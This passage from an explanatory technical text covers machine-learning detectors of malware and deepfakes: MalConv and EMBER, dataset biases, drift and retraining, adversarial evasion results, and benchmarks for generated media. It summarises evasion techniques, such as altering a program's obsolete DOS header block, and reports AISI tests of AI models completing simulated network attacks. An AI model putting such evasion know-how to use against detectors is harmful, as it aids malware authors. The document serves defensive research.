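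Sommer and Paxson did not conclude that machine learning is useless for security. Lecture notes from Stanford on the subject recommend narrowing the system's scope, favoring classification of known kinds of activity over outlier detection, and working out what the system can and can't detect. They also suggest using machine learning to find informative features and then building simpler detectors on them. An analyst could then check what an opponent would have to give up to change each feature.

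### Testing with an opponent

An **adaptive evaluation** tests a defence with attacks designed specifically against it. Such evaluations have repeatedly shown that published defences are much weaker than first claimed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), for example, showed this for ten methods of detecting altered images.

A good evaluation begins by stating the opponent's goal, knowledge, number of queries and permitted changes, since a success rate means little without them. The attack should target the whole system, including any filter or second detector, because an input that evades one part may not evade the others. For programs, testers should confirm that the altered file still works, and report any time or function lost to the alteration as well as the number of features changed. They need to redesign the attack after every update to the detector.

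A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the search was poor. Testers can reduce this doubt by giving the attack more time and knowledge, and by adapting it to the defence's design. Herzog and colleagues adapted their attack to MalSets by working out exactly how each addition would change its score. For a monotone classifier, the zero success rate follows from a mathematical proof, and the experiment mainly checks that the program implements the mathematics correctly. However, real opponents may not be limited to the changes that the proof covers.

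### Automation and the opponent's costs

Responding to a detector takes some skilled work, and AI systems can do a growing share of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether this is the start of a faster trend.

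AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that these tests took place in controlled environments. They measure task length and attack completion, but not whether a model can alter malware to evade a detector.

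AI may change little for some kinds of evasion, because ordinary software had already made them easy. Pierazzi and colleagues' tool added harmless code in minutes in 2019. AI could make more difference to changes that now require a skilled programmer. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing an imported function requires the source code, which people who buy ready-made malware may not have. If AI systems could reliably rewrite such programs without the source code, opponents could remove features that they can now only add, and a monotone classifier's guarantee would no longer cover those features. The AISI results don't show that this has happened. Opponents would still find it hard to give up features that the harm itself requires, such as encryption in ransomware.

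## Malware and intrusion detectors

MalConv bases a program's score on at most 128 short stretches of its bytes, so it is easier to find out what it relies on than it is for most networks. Much of what it relies on has little to do with whether the program is harmful.

### From two million bytes to 128 stretches

MalConv takes a fixed-length input of 2 MB. It pads shorter files with the value 256, which no real byte can have, and reads only the first 2 MB of longer files. After the embedding step, every file is represented by about 16.8 million numbers.

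Each of the 128 filters has a gate that multiplies its response to a 500-byte stretch by a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.9 reduces a response of 4 to 3.6, and a gate of 0.05 reduces it to 0.2. The network can therefore learn to suppress a filter's response to a pattern when the rest of the stretch doesn't fit.

Because max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest result, the score depends directly on at most 64,000 bytes (128 filters × 500 bytes), or about 3% of a 2 MB file. Changing any other byte affects the score only if it produces a new highest result. During training, the gradient from a file's label also reaches only the stretches of bytes that produced the highest results.

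Raff and colleagues tried networks with up to 13 layers of filters, which did worse. They also trained models on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, which takes far less memory. These models reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65 to 80% on test files. Most of a malicious program is code that harmless programs also contain, so a model trained to label every chunk of it malicious memorises the chunks.

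The researchers trained MalConv on files from an anti-virus company and tested it on two collections. One came from the same company, and the other combined malware from a public archive with files from a clean Windows installation and common applications. The table gives the average of the accuracy on malicious files and the accuracy on harmless files. The byte-sequence model checks for exact short sequences of bytes. The header model uses only about 300 bytes from the header, the part of a program file that describes the rest.

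| Detector | Training files | Company's files | Public collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 400,000 | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Byte sequences | 400,000 | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| Header only | 400,000 | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| MalConv | 2 million | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| Byte sequences | 2 million | 91.6% | 82.6% |

The byte-sequence model would have ranked first in both rounds if it had been tested only on the company's files. On the public collection, it got worse with five times the data, while MalConv improved by 5.9 points.

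Part of MalConv's error came from its decision threshold of 0.5. A training penalty on correlated activations raised its accuracy on the public collection from 83.3% to 88.1%, but its AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985. The network already ranked most malicious files above benign ones without the penalty, which mainly shifted the scores so that 0.5 separated the two classes better.

### Models on engineered features

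Anderson and Roth expected handwritten features to stay relevant, perhaps indefinitely, because Windows programs have a fixed structure that software can parse. Raff and colleagues argued the opposite, because malware often breaks the rules of the format, and a parser for malicious files therefore takes a lot of work to build and has to be maintained as malware changes.

EMBER2024 partly addresses that objection because its software still records some features when a file won't parse. These are the file's size, its byte counts, its entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) and which of 76 text patterns it contains. Android, Linux and PDF files get only this limited set of features. For Windows programs that do parse, the new version adds details of the digital signature, such as the time between the newest certificate's date and the program's stated build date.

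EMBER's features are harder to interpret than their names suggest. EMBER uses a fixed scrambling rule called hashing to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 positions, so two unrelated functions can share a position. An analyst who sees that position 312 raised the score may not be able to tell which function was responsible.

A given task may need only a few of the features. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained small decision trees to recognise six large malware families in EMBER2024. Accuracy stopped improving at ten of the 2,568 features. Two recorded imported libraries, and the other eight described how random the bytes looked, the properties of the file's sections (its separate blocks of code, data or icons) and one parsing warning.

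The older EMBER models also remain in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tests altered malware against a tree model trained on the 2018 dataset. The model's training data includes no files from the past seven years, so malware's success in evading it is little evidence that it would evade a current product.

### What MalConv was found to rely on

Raff and colleagues located the byte regions that MalConv used to classify 224 randomly chosen files. The header contained 61% of the regions that counted as evidence of malware and 58% of those that counted as evidence of a harmless file. Program code sections contained 13% and 15%, respectively. The researchers saw this as progress because earlier byte-sequence models had relied almost entirely on the header.

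Demetrio and colleagues, in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, were more critical. They used **integrated gradients**, a method that divides a network's score among its inputs. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives input i the share

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral averages the score's sensitivity to input i along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. Suppose f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The sensitivity to x₁ rises from 0 to 1 along the line, so its average is 0.5, and the same is true of x₂. The two shares add up to 1, which is the difference in score between input and baseline. Because the shares always add up to this difference, the researchers could total them for each part of a file.

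They applied the method to a 1 MB version of MalConv that Anderson and Roth had trained, with an empty file as the baseline. The code section had a large influence on the model's output, but parts of the header had more. MalConv also gave weight to a block at the start of the file that exists for compatibility with DOS, an operating system from the 1980s. Modern Windows reads only two values in that block.

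An attribution depends on the baseline, so it does not by itself prove that the network uses those bytes, but a direct test supported that conclusion. Researchers changed only bytes in the obsolete block, which cannot affect what a program does, and the network then classified 52 of 60 malicious programs as harmless. A defender can prevent this attack by replacing the block with a standard copy before scoring, but the rest of the header still affects the score.

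A header can predict the label because it records how someone built the file. Software companies mostly use standard tools, while malware authors often run their programs through packers, which add sections and change the header. Suppose that 80% of malicious files and 10% of harmless ones have an unusual header. On equal numbers of each, the rule "unusual header means malware" is right 85% of the time. But an unusual header doesn't make a program harmful. If malware authors change tools and only 10% of their files still have such a header, the rule does no better than guessing, although the malware is as harmful as before. The header is therefore a shortcut feature. It is attractive for training because every file has one and it follows a fixed format.

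### Tests that mix past and future

Suppose a new malware family appears in March and a research team collects 1,000 files from it. If the team shuffles its collection and holds out a fifth for testing, about 800 of these files end up in the training set. The test then measures whether the detector recognises close relatives of files it was trained on, whereas a detector in use would have had to classify the family's first file without training on any others from that family.

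New malware families appear often. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used a collection of Windows malware from 2024 in which 27 to 50% of each month's families were absent the month before.

In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues presented *TESSERACT*, a framework for testing malware detectors without this bias. It sets three conditions:

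- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for instance by whether they use recent system functions.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

The researchers tested three published Android detectors on about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which roughly 10% were malware. To summarise performance over N periods, they averaged each pair of neighbouring results:

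AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2

Here f(k) is the result in period k, and AUT stands for "area under time". If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods, its AUT is 0.7. Earlier publications had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware. The three detectors, trained on the first year of data and tested on the next two, had AUTs of about 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64.

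### Unrealistic class ratios

The third condition matters because F1 depends on how common malware is in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and has a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Share of malware in the test | Genuine alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.46 |

Researchers' datasets have often contained more malware than harmless software, partly because copyright prevents them from sharing commercial programs. According to Anderson and Roth, the dataset for PE-Miner, an influential detector, had 1,447 harmless files and nearly 16,000 malicious ones, so 92% of it was malware.

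### Artefacts of data collection

A detector can also learn to recognize where its training files came from, which is the same fault as the "from Microsoft" rule in the first section. Anderson and Roth give the example of the Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool that used seven features. Its harmless training files came largely from Windows, and critics suggested that it had learned to tell Windows files from everything else. On EMBER's test files, it had an extremely high false-positive rate and caught little malware.

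In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten machine-learning pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent real use. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. In 73%, training used information that would not be available in practice. They also trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps mainly from Google's store and malicious apps mainly from elsewhere. For this detector, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was that it contained the store's address.

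Network data also contain artefacts. For years, many intrusion detectors were tested on simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Every internet packet carries a counter called "time to live", which each router on its path lowers by one. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan reported that the values 126 and 253 occurred only in the attack traffic of the 1999 dataset, while most of the background traffic had 127 or 254. This was probably because the simulation sent its attacks from different machines, one step further away on the network. A detector could recognise many attacks from this one number, though in real traffic it depends only on how far a packet has travelled.

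### EMBER2024 and current results

Joyce and colleagues designed EMBER2024 to avoid several of these problems. They collected 50,500 files in each of 64 weeks, trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12. Harmless and malicious files came from the same weeks and the same source, VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 anti-virus products. They removed near-copies within each week but not across weeks, so a test file can still have a near-copy in the training set, as it might in real use.

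The labels came from a second scan at least 30 days after a file first appeared, which gave antivirus products time to be updated. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Joyce and colleagues discarded the files in between, which removed many of those a real detector would find hardest. The first EMBER dataset was easier still, because more than 40 products had flagged each of its malicious files.

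EMBER2024 has a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. The main collection has 2,709 files from 75 malware families that each appear at least ten times in the test period but never in training. However, 12 families make up 34% of all the malware, so a detector can score well by recognising a few large families.

The first section gave a detection rate of 94.48% on EMBER2024 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Li and colleagues retrained a detector every month and tested it on the next month's malware. It caught 70.3% on average, at false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The two results can't be compared directly because the detectors and files differ, but it would be unwise to expect the higher rate everywhere.

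Even the lower figure may be optimistic. Li and colleagues took their harmless files from clean installations of Windows and from common applications. Earlier models trained on this kind of collection had learned to recognise Microsoft's software. The files also had no collection dates, so the researchers assumed that harmless software was stable over time. A study of Android malware that Kalný and colleagues cite found that harmless apps contributed little to drift, which gives the assumption some support.

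### Rejecting and labelling uncertain files

A detector that meets unfamiliar malware can decline to decide. Transcend, a framework that Roberto Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, measures how unusual a new file is for each class separately:

p(class) = share of known files in the class that are at least as unusual as the new one

Suppose only 4 of 200 known malicious files and 2 of 200 known harmless files are as unusual as the new file. The p-values are then 2% for the malicious class and 1% for the harmless class. An ordinary classifier might still give the file a 90% probability of being malicious, because its two probabilities have to add up to 100%. The two p-values can both be low, and when they are, the system can reject the file and pass it to an analyst.

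Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterising a single program can take an analyst more than ten hours, so 400 rejected files could take 4,000 hours. **Active learning** limits this work by selecting the files whose labels would improve the detector most, having analysts label those, and retraining the detector on them.

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner, 2023) uses contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to place similar files near each other. In a simple version, two files at distance d in activation space add d² to the loss if they have the same label and max(0, m − d)² if they don't, where m is the minimum distance training tries to keep between files with different labels. With m = 10, a malicious and a harmless file at distance 4 add 36, and gradient descent pushes them apart. The paper's version also draws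 malicious files from the same family closer together than malicious files from different families.

Distances between representations can also help choose which files analysts should label. A label is probably useful if the new file lies far from all known files or close to files with different labels. Chen and colleagues found that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Their active learning method lowered the false-negative rate from 14% to 9% and the false-positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%, compared with the best earlier method.

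Retraining the readout alone may not be enough, because new malware can differ in ways that the old features don't measure. Kalný and colleagues cite Fabrício Ceschin and colleagues, who updated the choice of features as well as the classifier. This improved F1 by 22% and 9% on two Android collections, compared with updating only the classifier.

### Periodic and triggered retraining

A team can retrain a malware classifier on a fixed schedule or when there are signs of drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two approaches on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. They sorted each family's apps by date, divided them into batches of 50, and used 30 apps from a batch for training and 20 for testing.

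Their most successful trigger was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of an earlier batch. When the proportion of new apps outside the boundary changes enough, the system retrains. A second trigger groups the apps into clusters and watches how well separated the clusters are. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. None of the three needs labels. These are the results for a small neural network, with a typical setting for each trigger:

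| When the classifier retrains | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class boundary | 94.9% | More than 65% |
| Clusters | 94.8% | More than 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | More than 69% |

Triggered retraining kept most of the benefit with about a third of the work. This is indirect evidence for a malware detector, because the dataset has no harmless apps and the classifiers only had to tell one malware family from another. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test apps, because the batches were too small for a separate tuning set, and they describe the resulting accuracies as an upper bound.

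The design also hides some of the drift, because only one of the two families in each comparison had newer apps in each batch. The other contributed the same 20 test apps every time. If the classifier that never retrained got all of those right, its 82.5% accuracy would mean only 65% on the changing family. Retraining at every batch also requires correct labels to be available immediately, whereas Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days for theirs.

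Kalný and colleagues tested whether a drift signal can predict a fall in accuracy. They trained a new decision tree for every two-month window of EMBER2024, compared the features that successive trees used, and checked whether a larger change correlated with a larger fall in accuracy in the next window. When the trees separated pairs of malware families, the best signal had an average rank correlation of 0.419 with the change in accuracy. The share of files rejected by Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend, had a correlation of 0.230.

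Neither Transcendent nor the tree-based signal was consistently better. For one pair of families, Transcendent reached 0.854 and the tree-based signal 0.361, but for other pairs the tree-based signal was higher. Both signals were weaker at the task that matters most to a detector, separating malware from harmless files. On that task, one measure of change had a correlation of about 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so the same reading could precede a rise or a fall in accuracy. With so few windows per family, some of these differences are probably due to chance. A team that used such a signal to decide when to retrain would have to check it separately for each family and still retrain occasionally without a warning.

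### Drift and attack together

Li and colleagues examined whether a detector that adapts to drift can also resist deliberate evasion. Their subject was AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware that turns each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network pretrained on photographs. Every month it retrains on older labelled files and 500 labelled files from the current month. Its training minimises

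loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on new files + λ₂ × difference between old and new representations

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. A second network measures the difference in the last term by predicting from a file's representation whether the file is old or new. The encoder learns to make that prediction impossible, so that a readout fitted mostly to old files also works on new ones.

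The researchers considered two attackers. The first knows the whole model and can change each pixel of the image by at most 2 or 8 out of 255. This attack takes place in feature space, so it need not yield a working program. The second attacker sees only the detector's score and alters the program without changing what it does. This attack, called MalGuise, could enlarge the file by at most 5%.

Without a defence, the first opponent succeeded every time and the second in 12.9% of attempts. Li and colleagues then continued AdvDA's training on altered inputs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of malware each version caught when not under attack. All figures are averages over five monthly tests and three false-positive rates.

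| Altered files used in training | Image attack, 8 steps | Program attack | Malware caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Images, 2 steps, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Images, 8 steps, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Programs, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Programs, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Robustness to one kind of attack did not carry over to the other. Training on altered programs left the detector fully vulnerable to the image attack. Training on altered images had no clear effect on the program attack, since success rates varied by about 7 to 13 points from month to month. Training on images with 2-step changes cut the success rate of 2-step image attacks to 3.2%, but three quarters of 8-step image attacks still worked.

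Altering old files as well as new ones in training was essential against the image attack but did more harm than good against the program attack. When both were altered, 3.2% of the 2-step image attacks succeeded, compared with 28.6% when only the new files were. For the program attack, the total share of malware that gets through can be roughly calculated. The undefended detector misses 29.7% of malware without any attack, and if 12.9% of the remainder evades it, about 39% gets through. Training on new altered programs reduces the total to about 34%. Training on old and new altered programs raises it to about 70%, although that version has the lowest attack success rate in the table. It also takes 18.4 hours a month to train, 77 times as long as the undefended detector.

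The true totals under attack are probably higher, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. They did this to compare the defences fairly, but it left out the files that were closest to the threshold and easiest to hide.

The undefended detector's resistance to the program attack is surprising, because the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv. Li and colleagues suggest that changes to a few places in a program affect only small parts of its image, and that a network pretrained on photographs responds mainly to the overall structure. They did not test this explanation by swapping the encoder. The attack also uses the score to guide its search, so the success rate may be low partly because the score provided little guidance.

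For future work, Li and colleagues propose running two detectors, each trained against a different attack, and raising an alarm if either flags a file. They have not yet measured how well this combination resists attack or how many extra false alarms it raises.

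## Detectors of generated images, audio and text

Malware has to run on the victim's computer, which limits how far its author can change it, whereas a forged photograph or recording only has to convince people. A forgery's harm comes from its content, which a genuine photograph or recording could share, so a detector has to rely on signs of how the file was made.

### Signs of a forgery

Some generators leave traces in their images. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, subtracted a blurred copy from each image, averaged the remaining fine detail over 2,000 images and split the average into frequencies. Images from StarGAN and CycleGAN, both generative adversarial networks (GANs, an older type of image generator), had a distinct repeating pattern. Images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in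 many small steps, lacked this pattern. A detector that depends on GAN traces therefore won't find them if forgers use a diffusion model.

Editing leaves other traces. A face pasted into a photograph may have a different compression history from the rest of the image, or show signs of resizing. A fully generated image has no pasted area. It can still carry traces of compression, but these depend on how people saved the file. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images, in which compression and resolution helped to separate real from generated images. A detector could score well on GenImage by using compression and resolution as shortcut features.

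Forgeries can also contain inconsistencies, such as a reflection that doesn't match the scene, an impossible hand, or lips out of sync with the voice. Different generators can make the same mistakes, but these become rarer as generators improve.

### Everything else counts as real

Ojha and colleagues examined a standard detector of the time, a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 images from a GAN called ProGAN. They tested it on images from generators it had not been trained on.

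| Generator | Real images classified correctly | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open-source version) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On the last three, average accuracy is close to 50%, which looks like random guessing. In fact the network labelled almost every image real.

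Ojha and colleagues suggest that a network trained to separate ProGAN images from photographs misses other generators' images because the task only requires it to find ProGAN's traces. Once it can find them, the loss is low, so further training does little to teach it what photographs have in common. Suppose the score is 4t − 2, where t is the strength of the ProGAN trace and a positive score means "generated". A ProGAN image with t = 1 scores 2, and a photograph with t = 0 scores −2. A diffusion image also has t = 0, so it scores −2 however strange it looks. The paper calls the real class a "sink class" because it takes in any image without ProGAN's traces.

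A two-dimensional plot of the network's representations fits this account. ProGAN images formed a tight cluster of their own, while diffusion images were mixed with photographs in a looser cluster. Such plots distort distances, so the accuracies in the table are better evidence.

A poorly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. The researchers gave the network an unfair advantage by using each of the 19 test sets' own labels to choose the best threshold for that set, and average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%.

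### A frozen encoder with a simple readout

To fix this, they classify images with features that were not trained to detect generated images. They use the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a network that learned to match 400 million images with their captions, to turn each image into 768 numbers. One version of the detector stores these representations for all the training images, finds the ones most similar to a new image and copies their label. The other fits a single linear layer to the representations. The training data for both still consists only of ProGAN images and the matching real photographs.

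| Detector | GANs | Diffusion models and DALL-E | All 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 85% | 59% | 70% |
| CLIP encoder, trained on the task | 71% | 52% | 61% |
| Frozen CLIP, nearest neighbours | 93% | 85% | 84% |
| Frozen CLIP, linear layer | 95% | 82% | 81% |

The CLIP rows are the most informative because they share the same encoder design, pretraining and ProGAN data. Training the encoder on the task reduced accuracy on the newer generators to near chance, a more extreme case of the feature distortion described earlier. When trained on images from a diffusion model instead, the linear layer still ranked GAN images with an average precision of 97.3 (100 is a perfect ranking), compared with 60.2 for a network trained on the task.

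A frozen encoder also needs broad pretraining. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels did much worse than CLIP's, perhaps because CLIP's captions describe more of an image than a single label does. Even with CLIP, the linear layer reached only 66.6% accuracy on face swaps. On images from the generator CRN, its accuracy was 59.5% but its average precision was 96.7, so the scores separated the classes well but the threshold was badly placed.

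### Newer encoders and harder images

Ojha and colleagues' benchmark is no longer hard enough to distinguish between good methods. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), a detector trained only on ProGAN images reached 97.3% on it.

Researchers have therefore moved to images collected from social media and other ordinary sources ("in the wild"). *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on a modern pretrained encoder clearly outperformed specialised detectors on such images. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) extends the comparison to several frozen encoders and to generators newer than the detectors.

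Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of encoder. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), frozen CLIP reached 55.9% accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar forgeries, while DINOv3, which learned from images without captions, reached 73.4%. Captions rarely describe the fine texture in which generators leave traces, although Ojha and colleagues had valued captions for the detail they add.

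The readout can also fail to use information that the encoder provides. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) used PE, an encoder that can represent text and images in the same space. It set the linear layer's initial weights to PE's representations of phrases describing real and AI-generated images, rather than to random values. Average performance on nine in-the-wild collections rose from 84.8% to 92.9% with the same frozen encoder. *SSAFE* (2026), which also puts a linear layer on frozen PE features, attributes its good results to careful selection of the training images.

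Researchers have not settled whether the encoder should stay completely frozen. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), frozen probes generalise across generators, but methods that adjust a small share of the encoder's weights have won open competitions. Most of these papers present their own method, so their rankings are weaker evidence than independent tests.

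### Deepfakes in circulation

A **deepfake** is an image or recording, usually of a person, made or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of items that people had found suspicious. Journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public submitted items to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, and the researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It leaves out images and videos without realistic faces.

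Seven people labelled the material. They searched for the original source, consulted fact-checks, looked for signs of forgery such as lip movements that did not match the speech, and discarded items they could not label with confidence. For audio without a traceable source, they required audible signs of forgery and a positive result from at least two commercial detectors before calling it fake. The audio labels therefore somewhat favour commercial detectors.

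The researchers tested nine open-source detectors, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table gives the AUROC. UFD is Ojha and colleagues' linear layer on frozen CLIP.

| Medium | Detector | Earlier benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
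| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video figures in their table give an average fall of about 41%. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so most of these detectors lost nearly all their ability to rank fake items above real ones.

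UFD labelled almost everything fake, the opposite of the sink-class error. Its AUROC was 0.56 after retraining. UFD trains only a single linear layer on CLIP's final representation, so real and fake images were probably hard to separate linearly in that representation. However, the training set had fewer than 1,200 images, and a better-designed readout might have performed better with the same images.

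Some failures had visible or audible causes. Retrained audio detectors were about 18 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music, which is common in deepfakes. Retrained video detectors were about 35 points less accurate on videos where the manipulation affected something other than a face.

The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies. The best were 78% accurate for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images, compared with 75%, 86% and 69% for the best retrained open-source models. The small gaps for video and audio suggest that much of the companies' advantage comes from their training data. When the best image model flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

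No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' lower estimate for human analysts. That estimate comes from a repeat check of about a tenth of the items, in which labellers disagreed less than 10% of the time, so it measures their consistency rather than their accuracy against a known truth. The labellers could also look up where an item came from, whereas a detector receives only the file.

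### Newer video generators

The most informative evaluation from 2026 is *DF26*, in which Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues test video detectors. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking, had a language model describe four frames from each, and gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators. For the three open-source generators, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip. This produced 2,420 generated clips. All clips last five seconds and have the same resolution, no sound and no on-screen text, which removes several shortcuts that detectors could use.

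All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on CelebDF++, a recent benchmark of swapped and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26. Good results on face benchmarks can be misleading, since many detectors learn to recognise the people in the training videos, as *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) points out.

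Three of the detectors share a design called GenD but use different pretrained encoders. The version with PE scored 0.70, while those with CLIP and DINO scored 0.54 and 0.55, so an encoder that does best on photographs may not do best on video of people speaking.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single new generator, using only official statements, and tested it on casual videos and studio interviews. The last column averages the results over all generators and their versions.

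| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training on HunyuanVideo clips made Grok and Veo videos easy to detect, although the detector had never trained on videos from either generator. It did not help with Kling, and training on LTX clips lowered average detection performance. The old training data were thus a large part of the problem, but replacing them with clips from one new generator does not reliably improve detection.

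People also did poorly. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. They identified only 25.2% of the LTX clips made from a real first frame, about the same as the 24.0% of real clips that they wrongly called fake. Three detectors had AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those LTX clips. Volunteers identified 76.5% of the Grok clips as fake, while no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.67 on them without retraining. The detectors evidently used traces that people couldn't see, but missed inconsistencies that people noticed. The test did not include commercial detectors, and sound might have helped both people and detectors.

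### Distance from known fakes

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to frozen video, image and audio encoders that had not been trained to detect forgeries.

On a video benchmark with 31 generators, a probe trained on fakes from just one of them had an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for Effort, the best specialised detector. Effort also led on a benchmark of face images, with 0.83 against 0.80 for the probe. On DF26 it came last of the nine, although it had been trained on different data there.

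The audio probe was trained on an older collection of synthetic speech and tested on fakes from 84 newer English-language generators. It caught 88.8% on average, but the rate for individual generators ranged from 39.2% to 100%. The test set contained no real speech, so the false-positive rate could not be measured in this test.

To explain these differences, the researchers compared where each generator's output lies in the frozen representation. They used the Fréchet distance, which for a single activation is

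d = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation in each group. They then calculated

Δ = distance to the real training examples − distance to the nearest group of fake training examples

Suppose real examples average 0, known fakes average 4, and all groups have the same spread. A new generator that averages 3 has Δ = 9 − 1 = 8, and a linear probe should catch most of its output. If the generator instead averages 1, Δ = 1 − 9 = −8, and the probe should classify most of its output as real.

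Generators with a higher Δ were easier to detect in all three media. In the best layers, rank correlations were about 0.94 for video, 0.73 for face images and 0.78 for audio. Some correlation is expected, because Δ and the probe use the same activations, and the researchers picked the highest values among many layers. For images, Δ predicted difficulty best in a different layer from the one with the best probe.

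Pagon and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks reward general knowledge of images and sound more than forensic skill, and that some "new" generators differ little from those in the training data. However, fakes that a simple probe detects may still be realistic, since the LTX clips fooled people but not the detectors. The better-supported conclusion is that a detector's average score over many generators can hide the few it misses.

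### Machine-generated text

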